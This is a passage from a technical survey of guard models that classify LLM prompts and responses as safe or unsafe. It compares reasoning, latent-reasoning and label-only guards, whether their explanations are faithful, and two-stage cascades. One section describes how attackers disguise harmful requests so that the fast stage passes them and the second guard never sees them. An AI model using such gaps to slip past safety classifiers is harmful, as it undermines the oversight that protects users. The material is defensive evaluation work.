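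| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Across all nine combinations of training and test data, deleting every phrase ARBITER gave lowered the probability by 0.44 to 0.81. The drop was smallest on WildGuardMix, where the average probability stayed above 0.5. Either the phrases left out some of the words ARBITER relied on, or the remaining text was still harmful.

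Removing the words a guard lists as evidence gives better evidence of faithfulness than a consistency score, because it shows whether the verdict changes without them. But a guard can pass this test even if those words didn't cause its first verdict. Suppose a user asks, "How do I forge a doctor's note?" and the guard lists "forge". Without that word, the request is no longer clearly harmful, so any good guard would lower its score.

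Islam and colleagues don't report a control that deletes the same number of other words, so some of the drop in ARBITER's score could come from damaging the sentence. A stricter control would delete phrases chosen by a different guard. If deleting ARBITER's own phrases lowered its score more, those phrases would probably reflect something specific to ARBITER's decision.

The test also covers only unsafe prompts that ARBITER correctly flagged, so the results don't show whether the phrases are faithful when it flags a safe prompt. Reviewers often need explanations for these false alarms when a user complains about a blocked request.

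Written reasoning doesn't seem necessary for finding the phrases. Islam and colleagues trained another version to give only the verdict and the phrases. The next table gives each version's F1 score, in percent, for matching the annotated phrases.

| Data source | Without reasoning | ARBITER |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| ToxicChat | 69.3 | 69.2 |

These scores measure whether the phrases match the annotators' choices, so they test plausibility more than faithfulness. They suggest that a developer who mainly wants to highlight the harmful words may not need to spend time generating a reasoning trace. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a guard without reasoning.

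### Comparing explanations with annotated evidence

Most guard models provide no explanation to check. Of the 18 that Wu and colleagues tested on TRACE, only four gave one, and they came from the Octopus, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard families.

TRACE contains quotations that support each label, so Wu and colleagues could measure how many tokens an explanation shared with those quotations. YuFeng-XGuard's 8-billion-parameter model had the highest overlap, with an F1 of 11.7% on prompts and 13.7% on responses, while its verdicts had F1 scores of 88.3% and 86.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that guards are poor at identifying the evidence for their verdicts.

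The overlap scores are low partly because of how the metric works. The guards explain their verdicts in their own words, and every word that isn't in the quoted evidence lowers the score. Suppose the quoted evidence has 10 tokens, and a 60-token explanation includes all of them. The overlap F1 is 2 × 10 / (10 + 60), or 29%. If the explanation paraphrases the evidence and shares only four tokens with it, the score falls to 11%, even if a reader could easily find the right passage.

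Some of the failures are real, though. In one published case, Octopus correctly classified a prompt, a response and the main model's reasoning as unsafe, but its explanations didn't identify the harmful passages. An evaluator who scored only the verdicts would have counted all three as successes.

Developers could make the test fairer by asking each guard to quote the text before explaining it, then scoring only the quotation. The annotated labels seem reliable enough for this. When people re-annotated 1,000 TRACE items, their agreement with the benchmark's labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

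Even a perfect overlap score wouldn't prove that an explanation was faithful, because a guard might quote the passage that people consider harmful when something else in the text led to its verdict. A quotation, like a category code, is only a possible reason for the verdict. To find out whether it was the real one, the developer has to edit the input and see whether the verdict changes.

### When an explanation might still be useful

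A reviewer can check some claims in a trace without knowing how the guard reached its verdict. If a trace mentions a doctor's signature, the reviewer can look for one in the reply. The trace may save the reviewer time even if it only justifies a verdict the guard had already reached. Na doubts that reasoning improves moderation accuracy but accepts that people can use a trace to audit a decision, and suggests generating explanations only on request.

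Explanations can also help people find wrong labels. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to recheck GuardReasoner's apparent errors and showed them the model's predictions and explanations. The annotators all had master's degrees in technical subjects and experience with language models. They agreed in 93.8% of cases, and a majority vote settled the rest.

The corrected labels raised GuardReasoner's average F1 by almost 7 points and changed the scores of other models, as the table shows. All figures are F1 in percent.

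| Task | GuardReasoner 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 81.1 → 89.9 | 68.5 → 69.4 | GPT-4o with reasoning: 78.0 → 81.3 |
| Responses | 81.2 → 87.0 | 65.0 → 66.9 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 77.0 → 80.5 |
| Refusals | 90.0 → 96.1 | 56.3 → 60.8 | GPT-4: 90.3 → 90.5 |

Some of the original labels were probably wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro had no role in training GuardReasoner, yet its F1 on responses rose by 3.5 points. GPT-4o's gain on prompts is less independent evidence, because it wrote the reasoning that GuardReasoner was trained on.

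GuardReasoner's own gain is weaker evidence because the review covered only its apparent errors, so corrections could not lower its score. A fair review would also check original labels that GuardReasoner agreed with, since some of those could be wrong too.

Seeing the model's answer may also have biased the annotators. A fluent argument for one side can make a borderline case look clear, and all three annotators saw the same argument. Their 93.8% agreement could mean that the correct labels were obvious, that the explanations were persuasive, or both.

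On OpenAI's moderation test set, Llama Guard 3 led GuardReasoner by 79.7 to 72.0 with the original labels, but GuardReasoner led by 83.4 to 77.7 with the corrected ones. The corrections could be right, but they aren't a fair basis for deciding which model is better, because the annotators saw only GuardReasoner's side of each disagreement.

To measure the bias, researchers could divide annotators into three groups. One would see only the content and the policy, a second would also see GuardReasoner's explanation, and a third would instead see an equally fluent explanation for the opposite verdict. If annotators changed 30% of labels with no explanation, 50% with GuardReasoner's and 15% with the opposing one, the explanations would clearly be influencing them. If they changed about 50% in every group, the explanations would have had little effect.

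Liu and colleagues call their method a "crude proxy" for explainability and say it needs a more rigorous evaluation. They measured whether people agree with a verdict after reading its explanation, but didn't test whether the explanation describes how GuardReasoner reached that verdict.

Faithfulness matters more when someone uses an explanation to change the system. If the traces for 50 false alarms omit the user's stated purpose, a developer might add training examples with clearly stated purposes. If the guard was reacting to letterheads instead, the new examples may not stop the false alarms. Before collecting new data, the developer could remove the letterhead from a few flagged replies and see whether the verdict changes.

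## Training with reasoning but answering without it

Reasoning traces take time to write and may not give the real reason for a verdict. A developer can still train a guard model on them and have it give only a short answer once deployed. DT-Guard works this way and outputs only labels. Other guard models perform a few steps of computation before the verdict in their internal states instead of in text, which researchers call latent reasoning.

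### How DT-Guard learns

DT-Guard has 4 billion parameters and answers with an intent, a category and a safety label, in that order. To train it, Liu, Miao and colleagues collected 1.9 million prompts and responses from existing safety datasets and had GLM-5.1, a large general-purpose model, write a reasoning trace and all three labels for each. If GLM-5.1's safety label matched the original, the example stayed. Otherwise, GLM-5.1 judged it three more times. If all three judgments supported a new label, human experts either confirmed the correction or discarded the example. If the judgments were split, the example was labeled "borderline". After balancing, the dataset had 811,897 examples, of which 5.5% were borderline.

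In the first stage of training, every borderline example and half of the other examples have a reasoning trace before their labels. The rest have labels alone. The model then answers each training example three times with random sampling, and the number of correct answers determines what happens next.

| Correct answers out of three | Next step |
|---|---|
| 3 | No further training on this example |
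| 0 | More training on the correct answer, with a reasoning trace |
| 1 or 2 | Preference training on the model's own right and wrong answers |

The preference training uses DPO, as GuardReasoner's second stage does. DPO needs at least one correct answer to prefer, so when the model gets an example wrong every time, it learns from GLM-5.1's reasoning instead.

Three samples sort the examples only roughly. If the model gets an example right one time in five, there is a 51% chance that all three answers will be wrong. If it gets an example right four times in five, there is the same chance that all three will be right, in which case the model gets no more training on that example.

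### The format mismatch

The table shows DT-Guard's average F1 when it gives short answers. The last two rows add the later stages to the version in the row above.

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Reasoning in every example | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Reasoning in half of the examples | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Reasoning in all borderline examples and half of the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
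| Plus training on cases always missed | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| Plus preference training on cases sometimes missed | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

Adding reasoning to every training example made the short answers worse. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training format, in which the label follows a reasoning trace, and the format in use, in which the model answers immediately.

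The short-answer and reasoning formats may also interfere with each other, since a shortage of short-answer examples probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The even mix has about 400,000 of these examples, three times the size of GuardReasoner's entire training set, but the model trained on it still scored 0.016 lower than the one trained without reasoning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, found this kind of interference in models that solve math problems. They trained one model on direct answers only and another on a mix of direct and reasoned answers, then asked both for direct answers. The model trained only on direct answers wrote an average of 430 tokens per problem and got 53% right. The model trained on the mix averaged 2,971 tokens and got 77% right, because it kept reasoning in its supposedly direct answers. A guard model that must reply with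 three labels cannot reason in its answer this way.

Several changes shortened the math models' direct answers, including training on reasoned answers first and adding direct answers afterwards. DT-Guard's training nearly reverses this order, starting with a mix of both and ending with reasoned examples. Its developers didn't test the other order.

The size of the mismatch in DT-Guard also depends heavily on one test, HarmBench prompts, where adding reasoning to every example reduced F1 from 0.995 to 0.805. That drop accounts for more than half of the fall in the prompt average.

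### Where DT-Guard's gain comes from

The best mix of formats scored only 0.004 higher than training without reasoning. It did better on responses but slightly worse on prompts. On the prompt test sets, F1 rose from 0.665 to 0.723 on ToxicChat and from 0.874 to 0.936 on XSTest, but fell from 0.910 to 0.850 on Aegis and from 0.798 to 0.702 on Sorry-Bench. Qwen3Guard's loose reading also does better than its strict one on ToxicChat and worse on Aegis, so the mix may have made DT-Guard more lenient without making it much better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

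The even mix and the best mix differ only in their borderline examples, yet the best mix's average is 0.020 higher. If the even mix gave traces to half of its borderline examples, the two mixes differ in about 22,000 examples, or under 3% of the data. Borderline examples could be unusually useful for training, but Liu, Miao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

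Preference training made a larger and more consistent difference. It accounted for 0.014 of the 0.022 gain over training without reasoning. F1 rose on seven of the ten prompt sets, fell by 0.008 on one, and didn't fall on any of the seven response sets.

The answers in the preference pairs include reasoning, so this stage trains the model to prefer good reasoning as well as correct labels. This could also improve the short answers, because the same parameters produce them. But pairs of short answers might have helped just as much, and the DT-Guard experiments didn't test this. The model trained without reasoning also never went through the two later stages. The experiment therefore shows that the full training process works, but not that reasoning is necessary.

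DT-Guard's lead over larger guard models is also doubtful. It averages 0.886 on prompts, against 0.852 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, supposedly using Qwen3Guard's better reading on each test set. But Qwen3Guard is listed at 0.617 on ToxicChat and 0.685 on OpenAI's moderation set, while the Qwen team reports 0.828 and 0.813 with the loose reading. With those two figures, Qwen3Guard's average would rise to about 0.885.

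### Replacing written steps with internal states

When a language model writes a reasoning trace, it turns its internal state into a single token at each step, then reads that token back in. The token carries much less information than the state. In latent reasoning, the model skips the token and uses its internal state as the next input.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) used this method to build CoLaGuard from GuardReasoner's training data. The model first learns to write full traces. In each later stage, an internal state replaces one more written step. The table shows the stages for a shortened trace about the doctor's note.

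| Stage | What comes between the conversation and the verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user wants a false medical note. The reply supplies one. Using it would be fraud. |
| 1 | (state) The reply supplies one. Using it would be fraud. |
| 2 | (state) (state) Using it would be fraud. |
| 3 | (state) (state) (state) |

Training rewards the model for predicting the remaining text and the labels, and sets no target for the states themselves. A state is therefore useful if it carries whatever the missing sentence contributed to those predictions. CoLaGuard uses six states because about 80% of the training examples have six reasoning steps or fewer. A final stage removes any text left over from longer traces.

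One difficulty is that the base model learned to read tokens, and its internal states look different from the numbers that represent tokens. CoLaGuard therefore blends the two:

next input = 0.6 × internal state + 0.4 × average of likely tokens

The average weights each token by its probability. If the model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.7 and "forgery" 0.3, the average is 70% "fraud" and 30% "forgery". In the 8-billion-parameter version, a small extra network then adjusts the result. A guard that also used six states but without the blending had a macro-F1 of 81.8, compared with CoLaGuard's 83.8. Macro-F1 here is the plain average over test sets, with prompts and responses weighted equally.

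GuardReasoner's macro-F1 was also 83.8, but CoLaGuard was 12.9 times as fast, taking 342 milliseconds per query instead of 4,408. It wrote 12.9 tokens instead of 289.4. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, timed the same two models in batches of eight and found a similar speedup, with 59 milliseconds for CoLaGuard and 792 for GuardReasoner.

The speedup is smaller than the token reduction partly because the token count seems to leave out the six internal steps. Each step takes about 18 milliseconds, roughly as long as writing a token, so latent reasoning saves time only because it needs so few steps.

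CoLaGuard keeps the accuracy of GuardReasoner in a fraction of the time, but a good label-only guard can be about as fast and accurate. In the *REALGUARD* timings, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, a label-only guard, took 54 milliseconds, slightly less than CoLaGuard. With its loose reading, Qwen3Guard scored 83.7 on prompts and 78.8 on responses, while CoLaGuard scored 79.4 and 81.7.

### Whether the internal steps do any work

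Researchers have questioned whether latent steps compute anything useful. CoLaGuard builds on a method called Coconut, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested that method in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* by swapping reasoning between questions. When Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice exam questions using written reasoning it had produced for a different question, its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 61% when the internal states were swapped instead, so the model was getting its answers almost entirely from the question.

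In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) removed all the latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without them. They then used the same data to train models to answer directly, to reason in writing, or to use latent reasoning. On the puzzles, latent reasoning and direct answers differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the earlier advantage of latent reasoning probably came from training on good reasoning rather than from the extra steps. On arithmetic problems, the models needed some of their latent steps.

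CoLaGuard seems to get something from both. Sai and colleagues ran the finished model with fewer internal steps and measured its macro-F1.

| Model | Internal steps | Macro-F1 | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | None | 75.6 | 111 |
| CoLaGuard | 0 | 80.9 | 236 |
| CoLaGuard | 2 | 82.3 | 256 |
| CoLaGuard | 4 | 82.4 | 294 |
| CoLaGuard | 6 | 83.8 | 342 |

Even with no internal steps, CoLaGuard scores well above Llama Guard 3. The six steps add 2.9 points, but this probably overstates their value. The final stage of training always used all six, so removing them creates another format mismatch.

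*REALGUARD* includes a fairer test. Liu, Li and colleagues continued training the finished GuardReasoner models with written reasoning, with labels only, or with latent reasoning. The table shows average F1 for prompts, responses and refusals.

| Parameters | GuardReasoner | More written reasoning | Labels only | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.7 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| 3 billion | 82.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
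| 8 billion | 84.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 85.0 |

The labels-only column shows that a reasoning guard can learn to answer immediately with little or no loss. The largest drop was 1 point, and it came from refusals and responses, while F1 on prompts rose. Training on short answers seems to remove most of the format mismatch.

Latent reasoning beat training on labels alone by 1.2 to 2.1 points, but much of this gain came from recognizing refusals. Counting only prompts and responses, the gains were about 0.5, 0.7 and 1.7 points. Each figure comes from one run, and the standard deviation of prompt F1 between runs of the finished models was as high as 0.9 points. Only the largest model's gain exceeds that.

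The 8-billion-parameter model can stop reasoning early, and it used an average of 1.6 internal steps, while GuardReasoner wrote 269 tokens. This fits Na's argument that ordinary moderation rarely needs extra steps.

Internal steps help more when the classifier has to apply a custom policy. *LPG* introduced a latent guard that uses four internal steps for the user's intent and six for the policy. It was tested on examples with an average of about 14 rules each, and in some of them the rules were shuffled or the violated rule was removed. Accuracy was 68.1% for a version trained without internal steps, 72.2% with ten steps and 73.1% with written reasoning. The ten steps therefore provided about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from written reasoning, in about a fifth of the time that written reasoning took.

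The published tests of DT-Guard, CoLaGuard and LR-Guard, another latent guard, don't include recall at 1% false positives, where written reasoning can do the most harm. A guard that doesn't write down a conclusion before its verdict might produce less extreme scores. But latent steps could make the scores just as extreme as written reasoning does, so a developer would need to measure this.

### How LR-Guard compresses two readings of a prompt

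In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built LR-Guard to imitate ARBITER, their guard that writes arguments for both sides before giving a verdict. LR-Guard has 32 extra tokens with no fixed meaning. Eight stand for the safe reading of the prompt, eight for the unsafe reading and sixteen for the comparison between them. Software adds these tokens to the end of the prompt, so LR-Guard can process them together in one pass, whereas CoLaGuard has to compute its states one after another.

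During training, ARBITER serves as the teacher. For each of the three parts, the software summarizes ARBITER's internal states while it reasons in one list of numbers, and LR-Guard's states in another. Training then reduces the difference between the two lists:

difference = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. LR-Guard also learns to match ARBITER's probabilities for the verdict and to predict the correct label. If ARBITER got an example wrong, training leaves out its comparison and verdict and gives its two readings a quarter of their usual weight, so LR-Guard can avoid copying some of its mistakes.

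The next table gives F1 on prompts when each model was trained and tested on data from the same source. The last column shows the best guard trained on that source without reasoning.

| Data source | ARBITER | LR-Guard | Best without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 89.1 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| ToxicChat | 82.3 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

LR-Guard was about as accurate as its teacher. On data from other sources, it did better than ARBITER in four of six comparisons, and the differences were never more than 1.5 points. Its lead over guards that never used reasoning was also small.

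On single prompts, LR-Guard took 0.51 seconds and ARBITER took 9.82, a 19.4-fold speedup. In batches of 50, LR-Guard was 10.9 times as fast as ARBITER. Most of LR-Guard's half second goes to writing the final answer, which lists the harmful phrases. The model outputs the winning side first, after 0.07 seconds, so a program that needs just the verdict can stop there.

### What a reconstructed trace shows

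LR-Guard can also write out a trace after the verdict. A separate set of added parameters, trained to reproduce ARBITER's traces, uses the stored intermediate results for the prompt and the extra tokens to generate the safe reading, the unsafe reading or the comparison. The generated text had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.89 to ARBITER's traces, based on numerical representations of their meaning.

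One annotator also compared the traces for 100 prompts. The reconstruction preserved the meaning of the safe reading in 89% of cases, the unsafe reading in 95%, the comparison in 84% and all three in 72%. The comparison matched LR-Guard's verdict in 85% of cases, so in the other 15% the trace can't fully explain the verdict.

High similarity shows that LR-Guard can reproduce what ARBITER would have written, but not that the trace is faithful to LR-Guard's own decision. ARBITER's text may not explain even ARBITER's verdict, and the two models sometimes disagree. If ARBITER classifies a prompt as safe and LR-Guard classifies it as unsafe, a perfect copy of ARBITER's trace would support the opposite of LR-Guard's verdict. The similarity score might barely change if the trace supported the other verdict, because "the unsafe reading is better supported" and "the safe reading is better supported"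 differ by one word.

The part of the model that writes the trace also receives the prompt, so it could produce a sensible explanation without using the extra tokens. *REALGUARD* has a similar component, and Liu, Li and colleagues tested this possibility by withholding either the guard's internal states or the conversation from it. A language model then judged whether each explanation was acceptable.

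| What the explanation writer could see | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Conversation and internal states | 87.7% |
| Conversation only | 83.8% |
| Internal states only | 59.0% |

These figures are for the 8-billion-parameter guard. The internal states added only 4 points, so most of the explanations would have been acceptable even if the writer had known nothing about how the guard reached its verdict. Islam and colleagues don't report this comparison for LR-Guard.

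They do show that the extra tokens affect the verdict. When they replaced the internal states at those tokens with states from another prompt that had the opposite label, LR-Guard's confidence in the correct answer generally fell. When the replacement states came from a different prompt with the same label, its confidence rose on average. The second result suggests that the states carry a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe". If they mainly held an argument specific to one prompt, states from another prompt should have been a poor substitute.

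The same swap could test whether the reconstructed traces come from the states that influence the verdict. A researcher would replace the states, reconstruct the trace, and check whether it changes along with the verdict. If the verdict switched to "safe" but the trace still contained reasons for calling the prompt harmful, the trace would have come from the prompt and not from those states.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a related check on arithmetic. They read possible steps from a model's internal states, changed the question, and looked for the matching change in the states. They could verify a full line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. The check is easier in arithmetic because changing a number in the question has a predictable effect on each step. A guard model's developer would first have to decide how the trace should change when, for example,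 the doctor's signature is removed from the note.

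## Adding an explanation only when it is needed

If only a few decisions need reasoning, a developer can skip or shorten it for the rest. One way is to have the model give its verdict first and write an explanation only if someone asks. Another is to use a model whose reasoning can be switched on when needed or kept short. A developer can also use a fast label-only guard for the clear cases and a reasoning guard for the uncertain ones.

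### Verdict first, explanation on request

YuFeng-XGuard learns from examples in which the category token comes first and an explanation follows. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives the training objective as a sum of two parts:

log P(category and explanation) = log P(category) + log P(explanation, given the category)

The verdict and the explanation both depend on the policy and the text being checked. A program reads the first token and its probability, and can stop there. If an auditor wants a reason, the model continues writing from the same point.

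The explanation can't change the verdict, because the model computes the first token's probabilities before it writes the explanation. By then, the program may also have blocked the message. If an explanation contradicts the verdict, a developer can send the case to a person, but that requires a separate check outside the model.

An explanation shown without the score can also hide how close the decision was. In one of Alibaba's examples, the policy limits the terrorism category to text that openly glorifies the leaders of recognized terrorist organizations. The text praises an armed group as the only one that dares to resist. YuFeng-XGuard outputs "safe" with a probability of only 0.45, followed by an explanation that the text doesn't meet the narrower definition. If the probabilities cover only the listed categories, the unsafe ones totaled 0.55.

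Alibaba's researchers argue that training on explanations also improves the verdict, because the model learns to choose categories it can justify. The objective supports this only indirectly. Its second part takes the correct category as given, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing that category. But both parts train the same parameters, so learning to explain that a text promotes unofficial drug sales may make the model better at noticing such details, which would help it choose the right category.

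Training on explanations could also hurt because most of the training goes into their wording, as it does with GuardReasoner's traces. SingGuard controls this balance by weighting the label, the reasoning and the category separately.

Alibaba's published comparison doesn't show whether training on explanations improved the verdict, because every version learned from them. The comparison varies only the order of the answer and the use of reinforcement learning. To measure the effect of explanations, a researcher would train the same model on the same examples with the explanations removed.

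If reviewers request explanations for about 1% of decisions and each explanation takes 80 tokens, explanations add an average of only 0.8 tokens per decision. A request that arrives days later takes more compute because the model has to read the policy and conversation again. The developer also has to insert the original category token so that the model explains the recorded verdict and not a new one. The explanation is produced after the fact, like LR-Guard's reconstructed traces.

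### Switching reasoning on or keeping it short

Sreedhar and colleagues trained one model to answer both with and without reasoning. They gave half of WildGuard's training examples a reasoning trace and the other half only labels. A special token at the start of each prompt indicated which format to use. The table compares this dual-mode model with models trained on a single format. All use Llama 3.1 8B, and the scores are F1 in percent.

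| Training | Reasoning in use | Standard tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | None | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Dual-mode | Off | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Dual-mode | On | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Full traces | Full | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| One-sentence traces | One sentence | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |

On the standard tests, the dual-mode model was as accurate with reasoning off as with it on. It also beat the label-only guard by 1.5 points, although it was trained on only half as many label-only examples. Nearly all of this gain came from OpenAI's moderation set, where F1 rose from 72.4 to 79.6, and XSTest responses, where it rose from 87.9 to 92.5. Full reasoning had also helped most on these two sets, so the model seems to have kept that benefit without writing out its reasoning.

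This is better evidence than Alibaba's that training on reasoning can improve immediate answers. But the benefit isn't reliable. Sreedhar and colleagues found a gain of 0.9 points on Gemma 3 4B, and DT-Guard's short answers got worse when half of its training examples included reasoning traces.

Reasoning still matters when the policy contradicts what the model learned. Under CoSA's policy for a game that allows slurs, the dual-mode Llama model scored 76.5 with reasoning off and 86.7 with it on. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest leaving reasoning off for the policy used in training and switching it on for a new one. This worked less well for the dual-mode Gemma model, whose score with reasoning on rose from 79.7 to 84.2 on CoSA but fell from 86.5 to 82.9 on DynaGuardrail. A developer should therefore test both settings on the new policy before choosing one.

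Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its reasoning traces from an average of 15 sentences to between 1 and 10, then trained a model on each length. The one-sentence traces averaged about 15 tokens, compared with 300 for the full ones. The model trained on one-sentence traces matched full reasoning on the standard tests but scored 4.5 points lower on CoSA. One sentence may be too short to work out why a familiar rule doesn't apply.

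Without reasoning, the models took an average of 19 milliseconds per item when run in batches on eight A100 processors. Full reasoning increased this by 171%, to about 51 milliseconds, and one-sentence reasoning increased it by 35%, to about 26. One-sentence reasoning used a twentieth as many tokens as full reasoning but added a fifth as much time.

A model trained to write one sentence finishes its answer. Cutting off an ordinary reasoning guard after a fixed number of tokens is riskier, because the verdict comes last and the guard may not reach it. For example, IBM's sample code for Granite Guardian limits the output to 2,048 tokens. If the reasoning trace uses them all, the parser finds no score.

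When thinking mode is on, IBM's Granite Guardian writes a reasoning trace before its score, and IBM's parser returns the two separately. Both of IBM's example traces end with the statement that the score is "yes", so the probability of the "yes" that follows is a poor measure of how uncertain the model was.

The version 4.1 listing on Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, includes results for checking whether source documents support an answer. Average balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 0.760 without thinking and 0.764 with it. The listing gives a safety score, an F1 of 0.79, only for non-thinking mode. Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* guide says its software leaves thinking off by default to keep latency low. That seems sensible unless a developer's own tests show a larger gain.

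### Sending uncertain cases to a reasoning guard

In Liu and colleagues' measurements, a label-only guard wrote about 17 tokens per item and a reasoning guard about 260. If the label-only guard checks everything and passes 5% of items to the reasoning guard, the average is:

17 + 0.05 × 260 = 30 tokens

That is about a ninth of the tokens needed to reason about every item. Processor time falls less, from 35.8 milliseconds per item to about 15.7 (13.9 + 0.05 × 35.8), because both guards have to read the input.

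*CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that can answer immediately or write out its answer. It gives a general condition for when a two-stage system saves time, which is when the share of cases passed on is below:

1 − (time for the fast answer / time for the written answer)

The limit is 61% when calculated from Liu and colleagues' processor times. Using token counts instead would give 93% and make the two-stage system look better than it is.

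Some users would also wait much longer than the average. By the earlier estimates for writing one answer at a time, 95% of users would wait 0.08 seconds and the other 5% would wait about 1.3 seconds. A service with a strict deadline has to plan for the longer wait.

Most two-stage systems use the fast guard's confidence, the larger of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", to decide which cases to pass on. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) keeps the fast verdict if this confidence is at least 0.70 and otherwise sends the case to a deeper model. The fast guard averages 38.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the deeper model averages 21.8 on a specialized AI chip. Sending every case straight to the deeper model would be quicker unless the transfer took more than 17 milliseconds. The fast guard may still be worthwhile if it frees the chip for other work.

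The uncertain range can be centered on a value other than 0.5. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) introduces GuardChain, which uses a text-pattern filter, then a small classifier, then a larger model. The classifier passes items that score within a set margin of 0.5 to the larger model, blocks those that score higher, and allows those that score lower. According to the paper, the margin needs adjusting if the classifier's best threshold is far from 0.5. YuFeng-XGuard's verdicts on responses use a threshold of 0.8, so a range around 0.8 would make more sense for them.

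### Mistakes the reasoning guard never sees

A reasoning guard can't correct the fast guard's confident mistakes, because it never receives those cases. Suppose the fast guard checks 10,000 items and makes 1,000 mistakes, distributed as follows.

| Fast guard's confidence | Items | Mistakes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,500 | 800 | The verdict stands |
| Low | 500 | 200 | The reasoning guard decides |

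The fast guard alone is 90% accurate. Even if the reasoning guard were right about all 500 uncertain items, the whole system's accuracy would rise only to 92%. A reasoning guard that was 94% accurate on all 10,000 items would do better by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a system with unreliable confidence scores can lose accuracy unnoticed, because nothing flags the cases it should have passed on.

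A guard that reasons before every verdict would be a poor choice for the fast stage. It is slow, and Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so few cases looked uncertain. But label-only guards also make confident errors, as the tests of Qwen3Guard showed.

Attackers can make the problem worse by disguising harmful requests as harmless ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studies a two-stage system for detecting attacks on websites, where requests that the fast stage closes as harmless never reach the slow stage. A "benign budget" limits the slow stage's workload by capping the share of harmless traffic it checks.

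For a guard model, this budget works like a false positive rate, so it also limits how many harmful requests the system can catch. At a 5% false positive rate, Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned guard caught 63% of harmful requests without reasoning. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and sends every request this guard flags to a second guard that reasons. The second guard receives 63 harmful requests and 495 safe ones. The other 37 harmful requests get through no matter how accurate the second guard is, because they never reach it.

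The system could still beat the fast guard alone, which catches 40 harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. For the system to do so at the same false positive rate, the reasoning guard would have to clear about 400 of the 495 safe requests while catching more than 40 of the harmful ones. Its scores would probably be extreme, so the developer might need to average them with the fast guard's.

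Another approach is to train a separate model, called a router, to choose between guards. *SafeRoute* (2025) does this for two versions of Llama Guard 3. On WildGuard's test set, the 1-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 67.0 and the 8-billion-parameter version had 70.9. A hypothetical perfect router, which used the larger guard only where it was right and the smaller one was wrong, scored much higher than either while rarely using the larger guard. A real router doesn't have the correct labels, so it can't match that score, but it can learn which kinds of input the smaller guard gets wrong, even when that guard's confidence is high.

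The two guards also need to make different mistakes. In the GuardChain experiments, only 23% of errors overlapped between a small classifier and a larger model of a different type. The larger model could therefore correct many of the small classifier's mistakes, but only in the cases the classifier sends to it.

A developer can look for confident mistakes by sending the reasoning guard a random sample of the cases where the fast guard's verdict was confident. In the example with 9,500 confident verdicts, a 1% sample is 95 items and raises the average from 30 tokens to about 32.5. The sample would contain about eight mistakes. People would need to check the cases where the two guards' verdicts differ, and some where they match, because both could be wrong.

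### Measured results

*SingGuard* reports one of the most useful tests of selective reasoning, although it uses one model for both stages. In hybrid mode, the model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and stops if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, it checks the policy rule by rule and gives a final answer. The table compares hybrid mode with always answering quickly and with always reasoning. The text scores are F1, and the last column is accuracy under changed policies, all in percent.

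| Mode | Seconds per item | Text prompts | Text responses | Changed policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 72.0 |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 73.8 |
| Slow | 7.28 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 74.2 |

When policies changed, hybrid mode kept more than four-fifths of the gain from reasoning in less than a tenth of the time. On ordinary text, reasoning barely changed the score on prompts and slightly lowered it on responses.

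The timings suggest that hybrid mode reasoned about only 3% or 4% of items. Hybrid mode adds 0.24 seconds to the fast mode's average, while reasoning about every item would add 6.85 seconds. The real share may be higher, because a quick hybrid answer omits the category and takes less time than a full fast answer.

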